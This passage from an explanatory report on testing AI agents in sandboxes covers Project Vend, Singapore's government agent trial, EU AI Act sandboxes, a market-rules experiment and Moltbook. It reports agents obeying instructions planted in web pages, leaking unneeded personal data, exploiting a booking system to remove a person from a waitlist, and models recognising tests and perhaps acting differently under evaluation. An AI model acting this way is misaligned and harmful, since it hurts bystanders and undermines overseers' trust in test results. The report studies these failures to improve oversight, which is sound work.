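| Missed | Special orders took over the business | Buyers who chose only from the stock on display |
| Missed | The manager and the shopkeeper came to share the same views | One agent in charge and a sub-agent that took instructions |
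| Could not have contained | Employees and journalists kept inventing new tricks, including a forged board | No people to invent them |
| Could not have contained | Anthropic's staff grew bored with pressing for deals | No customers with moods or memories |
| Could not have contained | An unpaid refund or an illegal contract would have affected real people | No one to harm |

*Vending-Bench and the real shops of 2025.*

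The simulation was most useful as a warning that a competent agent could still fail badly, but it was a poor guide to why. Agents in Vending-Bench mostly failed because they misread their own situation, while the larger problem in the shops was that agents gave customers what they asked for. Designers now know to add a simulated customer who forges board minutes, but only because Long thought of it first.

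The comparison is not controlled, because the model, tools, prompts and customers all changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved the best result in the simulation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the first shop, and versions 4.0 and 4.5 ran the second. Anthropic also kept adjusting the set-up during the second phase, so even the before-and-after figures for the manager reflect several causes. By December 2025, Anthropic had machines in three cities. It could have placed a manager over only one shop, kept the model and tools the same in all three, and compared what each shop gave away per sale.

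## Supervised trials with governments: Singapore and the European Union

Anthropic set its own rules for Project Vend and could change them at any time. In a *regulatory sandbox*, by contrast, a public authority supervises the trial of a new product and agrees the terms with the developer beforehand. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts this arrangement into law, defining an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework in which developers build and test an innovative system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authority.

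A regulatory sandbox also differs from a simulation in its setting and oversight. The agents in GovSim fished in a simulated lake, and nobody was accountable when one of them starved. In a supervised trial, an agent that fills in benefit forms works on a real website or a close copy, for real or realistic users. An official from outside the company can stop the test. The developer knows in advance what it must do to enter, when the trial ends and what document it will receive.

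### An agent at a government website

In August 2025, Google and three Singapore government bodies began a four-month trial called the AI Agents Sandbox. The three bodies were the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to the Cyber Security Agency's *AI Agents* (2026). The partners tested *computer-use agents*, which look at screenshots of a web page and operate it as a person would. Google supplied the technology. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, Teo announced that agencies would get early access to Google's Project Mariner agent.

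The trial covered three uses with different levels of risk. In the first, the agent checked government websites and found the inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses that testers had planted. In the second, it tested the safety of chatbots by typing prompts into them. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* reports that the agent entered the prompts with close to full accuracy across languages and formats. Safety testing requires prompts that an ordinary user should not enter, however, and early on the model's own content filters blocked some of these as harmful, which interrupted the tests.

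In the third and riskiest use, the agent guided applicants or social workers through an application for social assistance. It noticed missing or inconsistent information, such as incomplete financial details, and asked about it. The testers also gave it personal information that the application did not require, to see whether it would leave this out. In a significant number of cases, the agent entered some of it, and only occasionally asked a person first.

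The agent asked for help when it had too little information but often didn't when it had too much. An official who relied on the agent's questions to oversee it would therefore miss most of the unnecessary disclosures. The agent also sometimes mistook text on a page for an instruction and went to other, potentially malicious, websites. Whoever wrote that text had some control over the agent, as did the sellers in Magentic Marketplace who hid instructions in their descriptions.

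The agencies' summary gives no error rates for any of the three uses and does not make clear whether real applicants took part. The planted faults and surplus details suggest that much of the material was prepared for the test. Google also helped write the findings on its own product and announced them in *Accelerating AI impact in Singapore*, a post about a new partnership with the same government. Even so, the account is fairly candid about failures.

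### When a person must approve

CNA's *Singapore could introduce AI agents to help improve public services* reports that the minister named three open questions at the launch: what provisions AI agents should be given, when humans should be involved, and who should be accountable if things go wrong. The trial partly answered the question of when to involve humans. The agencies recommend that a person approve higher-risk actions before the agent takes them. A person can review the results of lower-risk actions afterwards, provided that someone can reverse them and that those affected have a way to complain.

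Under such a rule, an agent might save a draft application by itself but need approval to submit it. The rule gives the reviewer formal authority over the submission, but that authority is only as effective as the reviewer's checking, as with Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss. An official who approves 200 applications a day will probably accept most of what the agent wrote. The agencies' summary does not report how often reviewers corrected or refused anything, which we would need to know to judge how effective the reviews were. An easy way to find out would be to plant errors in the agent's drafts, as the testers planted faults in websites.

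### Logging in as somebody else

The agencies also found in the trial that most digital services are designed for human users, and that identity checks, permissions and access controls may have to change to accommodate agents.

If a citizen lets an agent use her login to apply for assistance, the website records that she applied, and no one can tell from the log whether she or the agent entered a wrong figure. The login may also give the agent access to her tax records, although it needs only one form. A separate identity for the agent could name its owner and limit its access to that form. IMDA guidance on agents recommends this kind of identity management, along with limits on the tools and outside systems an agent can reach.

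Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026) describes Singapore's planned registry for about 150,000 public officers, which will track who owns each AI agent and what it does. Separate controls can stop an agent from deleting files or sending emails outside the government, and they remain in place if an office switches to another company's agent. Some officers were testing the system in June 2026, before a wider release.

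A registry of owners would settle who is responsible for an agent. But if a manager agent told a worker agent to send a file, the log would also need to record that order, or only the worker's owner would seem to be involved.

### Several agents, in discussion only

Participants in the Singapore trial discussed multi-agent designs, in which several agents review, criticise and refine one another's work. The agencies call such approaches "still exploratory". They expect agents from different organisations to need shared technical standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol. Neither the agencies' summary nor the account by Fintech News Singapore reports a test of any multi-agent design.

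The chatbot tests came closest to a multi-agent test, since one AI system questioned another. But the chatbot could not refuse the agent a resource, give it an order or vote it out, so the tests could not show how one AI system uses authority over another. Singapore was running further trials of agents in October 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, so a multi-agent test may follow.

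### What the AI Act offers a developer

The Singapore trial was a partnership between a company and several agencies, whereas the EU's AI Act makes the regulatory sandbox a legal procedure with rights and duties. Under Articles 57 and 58, any developer that meets published criteria may apply, alone or with partners such as the organisations that will use its system. Small firms enter free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The developer and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, and the authority can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

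The main protection is from fines. Suppose a company tests an agent that screens job applicants, and the agent breaks the Act by treating some of them unfairly. If the company kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it under the Act. The protection covers breaches of other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the test and gave guidance. The rejected applicants can still claim damages in every case.

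At the end of the trial, the authority writes an *exit report* on what the developer did, the results and the lessons. The report is evidence of compliance but does not certify the product. The bodies that later assess or inspect the product must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their procedures to a reasonable extent, but they can still reject the product. The public sees the report only if both the developer and the authority agree, so other researchers may never learn what the trial found about how agents behaved.

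Article 59 of the EU AI Act lets developers reuse personal data collected for other reasons in a sandbox, if the AI system serves certain public interests, such as health or public services. Among other conditions, the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. A developer could therefore test an agent on real benefit files, but could not let it decide those people's claims.

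Article 60 covers tests of *high-risk* systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Here, these are systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act to extend such testing to high-risk systems in regulated products. The next table compares the two routes.

| | Regulatory sandbox (Articles 57 and 58) | Real-world testing outside it (Article 60) |
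|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Developers of innovative AI systems that meet the criteria | Developers of high-risk AI systems |
| Agreement | Sandbox plan agreed with the authority | Testing plan approved by the authority; in some countries 30 days' silence counts as approval |
| Length | Fixed for each project, with possible extension | Six months, with a possible extension of six more |
| People affected | Safeguards agreed for each real-world test | Informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement, and a right to withdraw |
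| Protection from fines | Yes, on the conditions above | None provided |
| Document at the end | Exit report | No exit report |

*Two ways to test an AI system under the EU's AI Act.*

Article 60 also requires that people can reverse or disregard what the tested system decides. A recruiter can easily ignore an agent's ranking of job applicants, but meeting this requirement would be much harder with agents that trade with each other. If one agent's purchase leads five others to raise their prices, cancelling the purchase does not undo the price increases. A developer testing such a group in a real market would need a way to halt and reverse the whole chain of decisions.

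### One running sandbox and a later deadline

The Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. A European Parliament summary gives the same date.

Few countries were close to meeting the first deadline. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliamentary Research Service, reports that only Spain had a sandbox running in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans, which accounts for 26 of the 27 member states. That count is more than a year old, so some of the five sandboxes being set up may have opened since. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems.

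The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, to open an EU-wide sandbox. It would serve the systems the office itself supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model. An agent that a company builds on its own model could qualify. Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, would have priority.

### What a facility has to record

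A supervised trial also needs software that gives the right people access and records what they do. A group at Tampere University in Finland built a prototype with the industrial consortium DIMECC, after interviewing three companies about their needs. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, and a longer report, *AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, March 2026), documents the platform for potential users.

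Universities, companies and individual researchers share the platform. A new user registers, joins an organisation and requests a role. The platform is designed to approve low-risk roles automatically and send sensitive ones to an administrator for review. Software checks the user's identity, role, organisation and project before each later request reaches an AI model. The platform calls outside AI services on users' behalf, so users never hold the passwords for those services.

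The database holds users, roles, organisations, projects, access rights and quotas. A log records logins and administrative actions, including approvals. The group tried to enter other organisations' projects and to use services without permission, and the software blocked and logged the attempts. These were manual checks of a prototype, and the main components still lack comprehensive automated tests. The three companies seemed to care more about traceable approvals than about advanced models, though this is a small sample.

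Administrators in the prototype can approve requests for computing hardware, but their authority is only formal. The platform is not connected to any hardware, so an approval has no effect. Waseem and colleagues rightly conclude that a simulated approval process tests the logic of the procedure but cannot replace real enforcement.

They also state that their platform is not a regulatory sandbox, which would need a supervising authority, an agreed plan and institutions that can hold someone accountable. They cite Article 53, the number used in an early draft of the Act, but the Act in force covers regulatory sandboxes in Article 57.

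All the accounts on the platform belong to people and organisations, so the log shows which person used which model but would not show which of ten agents persuaded the others. A natural extension would give each agent its own account and role. The ten-agent budget could then run on such a platform, with the software recording every proposal, every refusal by the treasurer and every attempt to spend without approval.

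### Responsible owners and rival agents

These trials mostly concern authority over an agent. Singapore's registry lists the agent's owner, the AI Act leaves the developer liable for damage, and the Tampere platform records who had permission to use the agent. Simulations leave these matters out, since no resident of Emergence World has an owner who could be sued. A supervised trial can also test whether the person responsible for stopping an agent can do so.

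These trials hardly address authority among agents. The Singapore trial used one company's agent, and an EU sandbox plan normally covers one developer's system. When agents with rival owners interact, an agent can harm someone who has no connection with its owner. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* mentions an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. The new kit checks whether an agent respects its permissions, which might catch this. But the agent could not remove anyone in a trial where it was the only agent and the waiting list was empty.

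The AI Act does not rule out a joint trial, since developers may apply with partners. Two competitors in one would have to let each other's agents into the test, share logs that may contain business secrets, and agree beforehand who pays if a deal between the agents harms a customer. To protect those secrets, the authority could hold the combined log and show each company only its own part.

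## Why a sandbox result may fail outside

In nearly all of these cases, one organisation ran every agent. It chose the models, wrote the instructions and could stop the run. Most of the agent groups also had no contact with people and handled nothing of value. The table shows how much of a real deployment each case included.

| Case | Who ran the agents | People taking part | Real effects |
|---|---|---|---|
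| Fisheries, Hierarchical Game and *The Delegation Dilemma* | One research team each | None | None |
| Emergence World | Emergence AI | None in the town, though its agents could read the web | Few |
| Magentic Marketplace | One research team | None | None |
| Project Deal | Anthropic | 69 employees | Goods changed hands in one of four versions |
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Employees and journalists | Goods, money and debts |
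| Singapore trial | Google and three government bodies | Testers, and perhaps applicants | Unclear |

*Features of a real deployment in each case.*

Agents with rival owners never met in any of them. The agents in Project Deal bargained for different people, but Anthropic ran them all.

A feature missing from the sandbox affects whether a result holds outside only if it would change what the agents do. The rules of interaction are the easiest feature to check, because a researcher can change them and leave everything else alone.

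### One market under five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, did this with a market of four buyers and four sellers. Each agent can trade one unit per period. The unit is worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the four buyers and costs the four sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. Agents know only their own figure and the market's public history. If the first buyer trades with the first seller, the two gain 70 between them, and the price only determines how they split it. The best possible outcome is three trades, which create

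(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

per period. A fourth trade would lose money, because the last buyer values the unit at 50 and the last seller's cost is 85.

Chupilkin kept these figures fixed and changed only how the agents could trade.

- In a *call market*, everyone submits a sealed bid or asking price, and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- With *posted offers*, sellers name prices and each buyer accepts one or passes.
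- With *posted bids*, buyers name prices and each seller accepts one or passes.
- In a *continuous double auction*, agents arrive one at a time in random order. They can accept the best standing offer, post their own or pass.
- In *bilateral bargaining*, the software pairs buyers and sellers at random. Each makes one proposal, and they trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price.

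Four models each played ten markets of five periods under every rule, which gives 1,000 market periods in total.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
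| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

*Percentage of the possible gains from trade that the agents achieved.*

Changing the rule moved the outcome at least as much as changing the model. The best rule beat the worst by 32 points on average, while the best model beat the worst by 24. The ranking of the models also depended on the rule. Gemini was perfect in the call market but by far the worst in the continuous auction. A company that chose Gemini after testing it in the call market and then deployed it in the continuous auction would have picked the weakest of the four models for that job.

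The rule also determined who gained more. Buyers received 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers named the prices, but only 14.3 per cent when buyers named them. The agents who set prices made such attractive offers that the other side took most of the benefit. A designer who let sellers set prices in order to strengthen them would have reduced their share of the gains.

Some of the differences come from the rules and would appear with any traders. Random pairing sometimes matches two agents who cannot profit from trading with each other. Even if every pair that could gain did trade, bilateral bargaining would achieve on average 101.25 of the possible 120, or 84 per cent. Gemini's 81 per cent is therefore close to the maximum, while Claude Sonnet's 33 per cent reflects many missed deals. The call market's rules instead help its agents, because the software does the matching for them.

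The experiment is small, with one set of values and costs, no conversation and no real money. Chupilkin presents the results as evidence that rules matter, not as stable measurements of the models. But the rules differed less from each other than a typical sandbox differs from a firm. If ten agents send their proposals to a treasurer all at once in a test but one by one in practice, that difference alone may make the test misleading.

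A developer can often avoid this problem because the rules are the easiest part of a deployment to copy. A firm that plans to run a call market can test that market using the same code. This works as long as the firm controls the rules it will operate under.

### One owner, a federation or nobody in charge

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

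| Setting | Who governs | Why agents' owners can trust each other | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | One organisation governs every agent | There is only one owner, which knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
| Federation | Several organisations accept shared rules | The shared framework vouches for members | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework |
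| Open environment | No central authority, only voluntary standards | They verify each other, or have no basis for trust | Each organisation for its own agents, and collective action |

*Three ownership settings for groups of agents.*

An insurer that processes claims with its own agents can read every prompt and replace any agent. If it joins a marketplace with other insurers, it can still do this for its own agents, but it needs the others' consent to change the rules. On the open internet, it may not know who runs the agent on the other side, and its main protection is to refuse the deal.

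Separate owners could undermine the treasurer rule. Suppose each of the nine proposing agents belongs to a different firm. Each firm gains if its agent gets more of the budget, so it may instruct the agent to exaggerate its needs or ignore refusals. The treasurer cannot read those instructions. After a failure, investigators would have to combine logs from ten organisations to find out what happened. These problems do not arise in a sandbox where a single research team writes all ten prompts.

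There is little direct evidence for this, since the framework comes mostly from reasoning about risks and from consultations with industry. BazaarBench, the simulated second-hand market, provides some indirect evidence. The agents tested in it earned more when Wang and colleagues told them to exploit other traders, and a self-interested owner could give the same instruction.

A deployment's setting can also change without the company deciding to change it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a service built for human customers will interact with an outside agent as soon as a customer sends one. The company's earlier tests would then no longer match the conditions in which the service operates.

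For many deployments, though, a sandbox with one owner is the right comparison. Up to mid-2026, companies in the consultations rarely connected agents on purpose, and those that did usually had one agent hand tasks to others inside the same system, which closely resembles an experiment with a manager and workers under one owner. Mixed ownership may also bring less variety than it seems to. The Gradient Institute cites a study of over 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Agents from rival firms could therefore share many of the blind spots that a single-model sandbox reveals.

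### Ninety relations or 999,000

In a group of *n* agents, each can influence *n* − 1 others, so there are

*n*(*n* − 1)

directed relations. Ten agents have 90 and a thousand have 999,000. The population grows by a factor of 100 and the number of relations by a factor of 11,100.

Rare events are hard to find in a small sandbox because it contains few relations between agents. Suppose that each month, one relation in 10,000 produces a secret deal to approve each other's proposals. Ten agents have 90 relations, counting each direction separately, and would produce such a deal about once in nine years. A thousand agents have 999,000 relations and would produce about 100 deals a month. Size also affects who holds effective authority. A treasurer can read everything that nine colleagues write, but with 999 colleagues it must rely on samples, summaries or deputies, and whoever writes the summaries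 gains influence.

Large groups, however, use only a tiny fraction of their possible relations. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected comments from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. These comments connected 22,620 agents through 68,207 of roughly 512 million possible directed links, or about three links per agent. The collection covers only part of the site's comments, so the true number is higher, but most pairs of agents evidently never interacted. In 85.9 per cent of cases, an agent first contacted another by commenting on a new post with few votes that had appeared in its feed.

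The feed therefore had much the same power over attention as the search program in Magentic Marketplace. A simulation with a thousand agents that all see each other's messages could model such a network less accurately than one with fifty agents and a realistic feed.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook is also the best-known attempt to let agents with many different owners interact in the open. It launched in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents had debated their own consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) mentions reports that the site had produced "spontaneous governance structures", but warns against reading too much into such demonstrations. If agents had built those structures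 by themselves, it would suggest that self-government can arise in an open environment without a designer.

Ning Li tried to measure how much of the activity came from the agents. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes each agent at regular intervals, on this site at least four hours apart. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post and goes back to sleep. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post can do so at any time. The measure of irregularity is the *coefficient of variation*:

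standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days, and 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification. Of these, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

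Weaknesses in the measure make the human share uncertain. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, scores about 0.71 with no human involved, so it would not count as autonomous. An interruption can raise the score further. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours after a security breach on 31 January. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.45 and counts as human-influenced, unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown.

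The result for the six themes is also weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the first poster's timing for only four of them. With 15 per cent of agents counted as autonomous, four first posters picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time. All six themes became less common after the shutdown. Li takes this as a sign that most of them depended on human effort, but novelty could have worn off in the same period.

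Li uses the shutdown as the main check on the method but describes its outcome inconsistently. Li writes in one passage that human-influenced agents returned first and made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours, but in another that the autonomous agents resumed before human operators did. Since every owner had to log in again, an early return may show only that an agent had an attentive owner.

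Li's restart date of 3 February also conflicts with the figure of 44 hours, because it would make the shutdown 68 hours long. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) records 19,753 agents in the site's comment network on 2 February, so the site was probably back by then. That would match the 44-hour figure, but some comparisons of activity before and after the restart may then use the wrong restart date.

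The stronger evidence of human control does not depend on timing. According to Ning Li, security researchers found that about 17,000 people operated the 1.5 million registered agents, and the exposed database let outsiders post as any agent. Four accounts wrote about 30 per cent of the collected comments, almost all on a single day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This evidence does not prove that the agents' government arose spontaneously or that humans directed all of it.

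The number of agents per person matters for any voting rule. The average owner on Moltbook has 88 agents, and would have 88 votes if each agent had one. The 70 per cent rule in Emergence World limited power because nobody could add voters at will. In an open network, whoever registered the most accounts could gain control under the same rule.

Like agents on Moltbook, agents in real deployments will have owners who rewrite their instructions, speak through them or run several at once. In that respect Moltbook is a better guide to an open deployment than a town whose agents have no owners. Because people influence its agents, it is weak evidence of what agents would do by themselves, although it became famous for claims that it showed this.

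### Influence without lasting leaders

Li and colleagues asked whether Moltbook's agents influenced each other at all. Their data covered 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they could measure how similar two posts were.

One test of whether agents learned from votes compared each group of ten posts by an agent with its next ten. An agent that learned would write more like its best-rated posts and less like its worst-rated ones. The measured shift was no different when the ratings were shuffled at random. A second test compared the 20 posts before and after an agent commented on someone else's post. The agent's own posts became no more similar to that post than to a random one from the same day.

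The researchers used PageRank to look for leaders. An agent's PageRank score rises when it attracts comments, especially from agents that attract many themselves. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and they were different agents from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those had comments that named an account or post, and only one received valid references.

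These results are evidence against lasting effective authority on Moltbook, but each test could miss some of it. An agent can carry out another's request without changing the subjects it writes about. The 45 questions are especially weak evidence. A third of them received comments, compared with 81 per cent of all posts in the same data, so agents may have ignored them for reasons unrelated to whether they recognised any leaders. Li and colleagues also assume that no humans took part. If people wrote many of the posts, the lack of learning is weak evidence about the agents. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research that found the opposite on votes, that agents shifted towards content others had upvoted.

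Moltbook's results still differ strikingly from those of the small sandboxes. In the Hierarchical Game, incumbents almost always won re-election. Its agents saw the whole history and had an office to fill, while Moltbook's agents saw only what was in their feeds and had no such office. The difference in results could come from the number of agents, what they could see, or whether there was an office, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

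### When agents recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of ordinary chats.

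In that experiment, researchers asked the models to use the ability being measured, but models also raise the possibility of a test unprompted. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated tester. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

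A model that recognizes it is in a sandbox could behave better or worse than it would outside. It may follow rules more carefully because it expects someone to grade it, or take more risks because it has concluded that the fish, credits or victims do not exist. A model that empties the pool as king in SovSim might therefore be more careful with a real company's budget, while a model that behaves well as a sandbox treasurer might be less careful with that budget.

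Far less is known about groups. One agent could mention its suspicion in a shared chat and change how all the others act. If each of ten agents independently had a 13 per cent chance of voicing suspicion, at least one would do so in about three-quarters of runs. This is only an illustration, because the 13 per cent rate comes from a different kind of test and agents that share a model are not independent. It is also unknown whether the others would believe the suspicious agent, or whether a group would act on a suspicion that no member voiced.

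Whether an agent recognizes a test matters less for failures caused by a lack of skill. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss in a shop that used real money, so that mistake did not depend on recognizing a test. An agent that cannot calculate a sustainable catch will get it wrong whether or not it thinks the lake is real. Recognition is most likely to distort results about restraint, honesty and obedience, because an agent can choose to display them.

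### Tighter walls and a smaller world

In 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments. Developers can respond by sealing sandboxes more tightly, but each connection they remove may have exposed the agents to an influence they will meet in deployment.

In Project Vend, a journalist's forged board minutes undid the AI manager's authority in the newsroom. No outsider could have sent such a file to an agent in Vending-Bench, so someone who tested the manager only in that kind of sealed simulation could have concluded that its position was safe.

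Agents may also recognise a sealed environment as a test more easily. Its news never changes, its web searches return a few prepared pages, and its strangers all write in a similar style. Stronger containment could therefore remove some of the pressures on agents and also make their behaviour less natural.

Developers can copy some outside influences into a closed sandbox, but only those that someone has thought of. They can replay old news or, as Andon Labs did in its second version of Vending-Bench, add dishonest suppliers. For other questions, the outside world hardly matters. The king played by GPT-4o-mini destroyed the shared pool although nobody pushed it to. A forged document or a hostile stranger probably wouldn't have made it more restrained, though a regulator who could overrule it might have.

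### Resembling people and resembling deployed agents

Many criticisms of simulated societies concern whether language-model agents behave like the voters, shoppers or employees they stand in for in social science research. Someone testing a company's purchasing agents needs to know whether the agents will behave in use as they did in the sandbox, which they could do even if they behave nothing like people.

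In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026, first published in June 2025), Wu, Peng and colleagues argue that language models act like an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but it chose other numbers much less often than people did, so its answers varied too little. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked the amount of variation. Most of those that did found less variation than among humans.

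Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, which they cite, helps explain why variety among agents matters. Suppose ten employees want to dismiss a corrupt treasurer, but each will speak up only after a certain number of others have. If those numbers run from 0 to 9, the first person speaks, then the second, until all ten have spoken. If everyone instead has the average threshold of 4.5, nobody speaks, so a simulation that modeled every employee as the average one would wrongly predict that the treasurer stays.

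The lack of variety among copies of one model is a serious objection to using a sandbox to predict what human employees would do. The objection is much weaker if the company is going to deploy ten copies of one model, because the deployed group will have the same lack of variety. If all ten copies in the sandbox wait for someone else to object, the test has revealed a real danger. But if the deployed agents will have different models, memories and owners, ten identical agents vary too little to represent them. The sandbox would also miss any effect of mixing models, such as the normative drift that Akkil and colleagues report.

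Li and Tao, writing in March 2026, limit their argument to agents used as stand-ins for people. They object that a model can sound like a voter or a patient without making decisions as one would. This objection does not apply to a company's purchasing agent, which does not have to sound like anybody. But another of their arguments does apply to it. They hold that the same population can behave very differently under another voting rule, ranking system or form of enforcement, and that simulations often treat these as technical details. Chupilkin's market shows such a change in behavior among agents that represent only themselves.

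Their warning about wording also applies here, because small changes in a prompt can alter results that researchers then attribute to a policy. In Rehm's fishery, a short note in the prompt could determine whether most agents accepted their own expulsion. A deployed agent will read text that its designers did not write, so its behaviour may depend on wording that no test included.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, consider this kind of simulation valuable in games and training exercises, conditionally acceptable for exploring hypotheses, and unsupported for precise forecasts such as election results. They also warn of "physics washing", in which an exact simulated world makes unvalidated behaviour seem credible. The fisheries are open to this criticism on either kind of transfer. The software calculates fish regrowth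 without error, but that does not make a vote to expel an agent more likely to recur elsewhere.

Different criticisms apply to different cases. Ji and colleagues tested a theory of Chinese rural society, so the lack of human variety matters for their study. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* compares its kings with people but also aims to find failures in groups of agents, so both sets of criticisms apply. Magentic Marketplace mainly studies agents that will shop for people, so its assistants need not shop as people do.

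A company can test an agent in a sandbox using the same model, instructions and code that it will later deploy. Simulations of people lack this advantage, because a simulated voter is never the actual voter. However, the match between the tested and deployed agents may not last. Chupilkin notes that providers can change their models, and the test results then apply to an agent that is no longer in use.

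## How to test whether a lesson carries over

A company cannot be certain beforehand that a sandbox result will hold in its own deployment, but it can gather evidence in stages while mistakes still do little harm. The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on how to do this for organisations that control every agent involved. Its central concept is *validity*, which means whether a test measures what it should and whether its results support the decision that someone wants to base on them.

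### Five kinds of validity

Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. The table applies each to the claim that an elected leader prevents collapse, a lesson a reader might draw from the fishery with elections.

| Kind | Question | The claim about elected leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | The candidates ranged from altruistic to competitive, but no leader could punish anyone and no run exceeded six cycles |
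| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted standard, such as real outcomes? | The study had no real deployment to compare with the fishery |
| Construct | Does the test measure the thing it is meant to measure? | Elections also brought in candidates with instructions to care about the group, who fish modestly even if they lose |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | A company's agents might share computing time instead of fish and vote under another rule |
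| Consequential | What happens if someone relies on the result and it is wrong? | A company might drop its spending cap because it trusts the leader, and lose the whole budget |

*Five kinds of validity applied to one claim.*

The claim is too strong even inside the sandbox, because some groups with elected leaders collapsed. "Elected leaders delay collapse on average" would fit the data better.

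It is also unclear what caused the delay. Faulkner and colleagues note that rival candidates can criticize a leader's conduct in their election agendas or in the discussion. Part of the benefit may therefore come from rivals who want the job. A company that appointed one permanent leader would lose that part, even if the leader was as well-meaning as those who won elections in the fishery.

Consequential validity depends on what the company does with the result. The company loses little from a wrong claim if it keeps its spending cap and adds an elected leader. Evidence that is good enough for that decision may be far too weak to justify removing the cap.

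### Four stages and a reason to stop

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real harm than the last. Suppose a company wants its ten agents to elect a treasurer every month. The agents share a budget of computing credits that refills in proportion to what they leave unspent.

1. *Simulation and probing.* The agents play a simplified game, such as the fishery.
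2. *Sandboxed testing.* The agents get the prompts, tools and payment software of the planned deployment, but the credits are worthless and the agents can't reach anything outside.
3. *Pilot.* One department uses real credits, with a low spending cap and a person watching closely.
4. *Full deployment with monitoring.* Every department takes part. Alerts cover the known failures, and staff have a way to report new ones.

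Each stage should confirm what the company learned in the one before. Reid and colleagues advise the company to investigate any discrepancy before going further. They set no thresholds, so the company has to choose its own, preferably before it sees any results. It could decide to stop if the budget collapses more often than the previous stage suggested, or if the agents fail in a way nobody has seen before.

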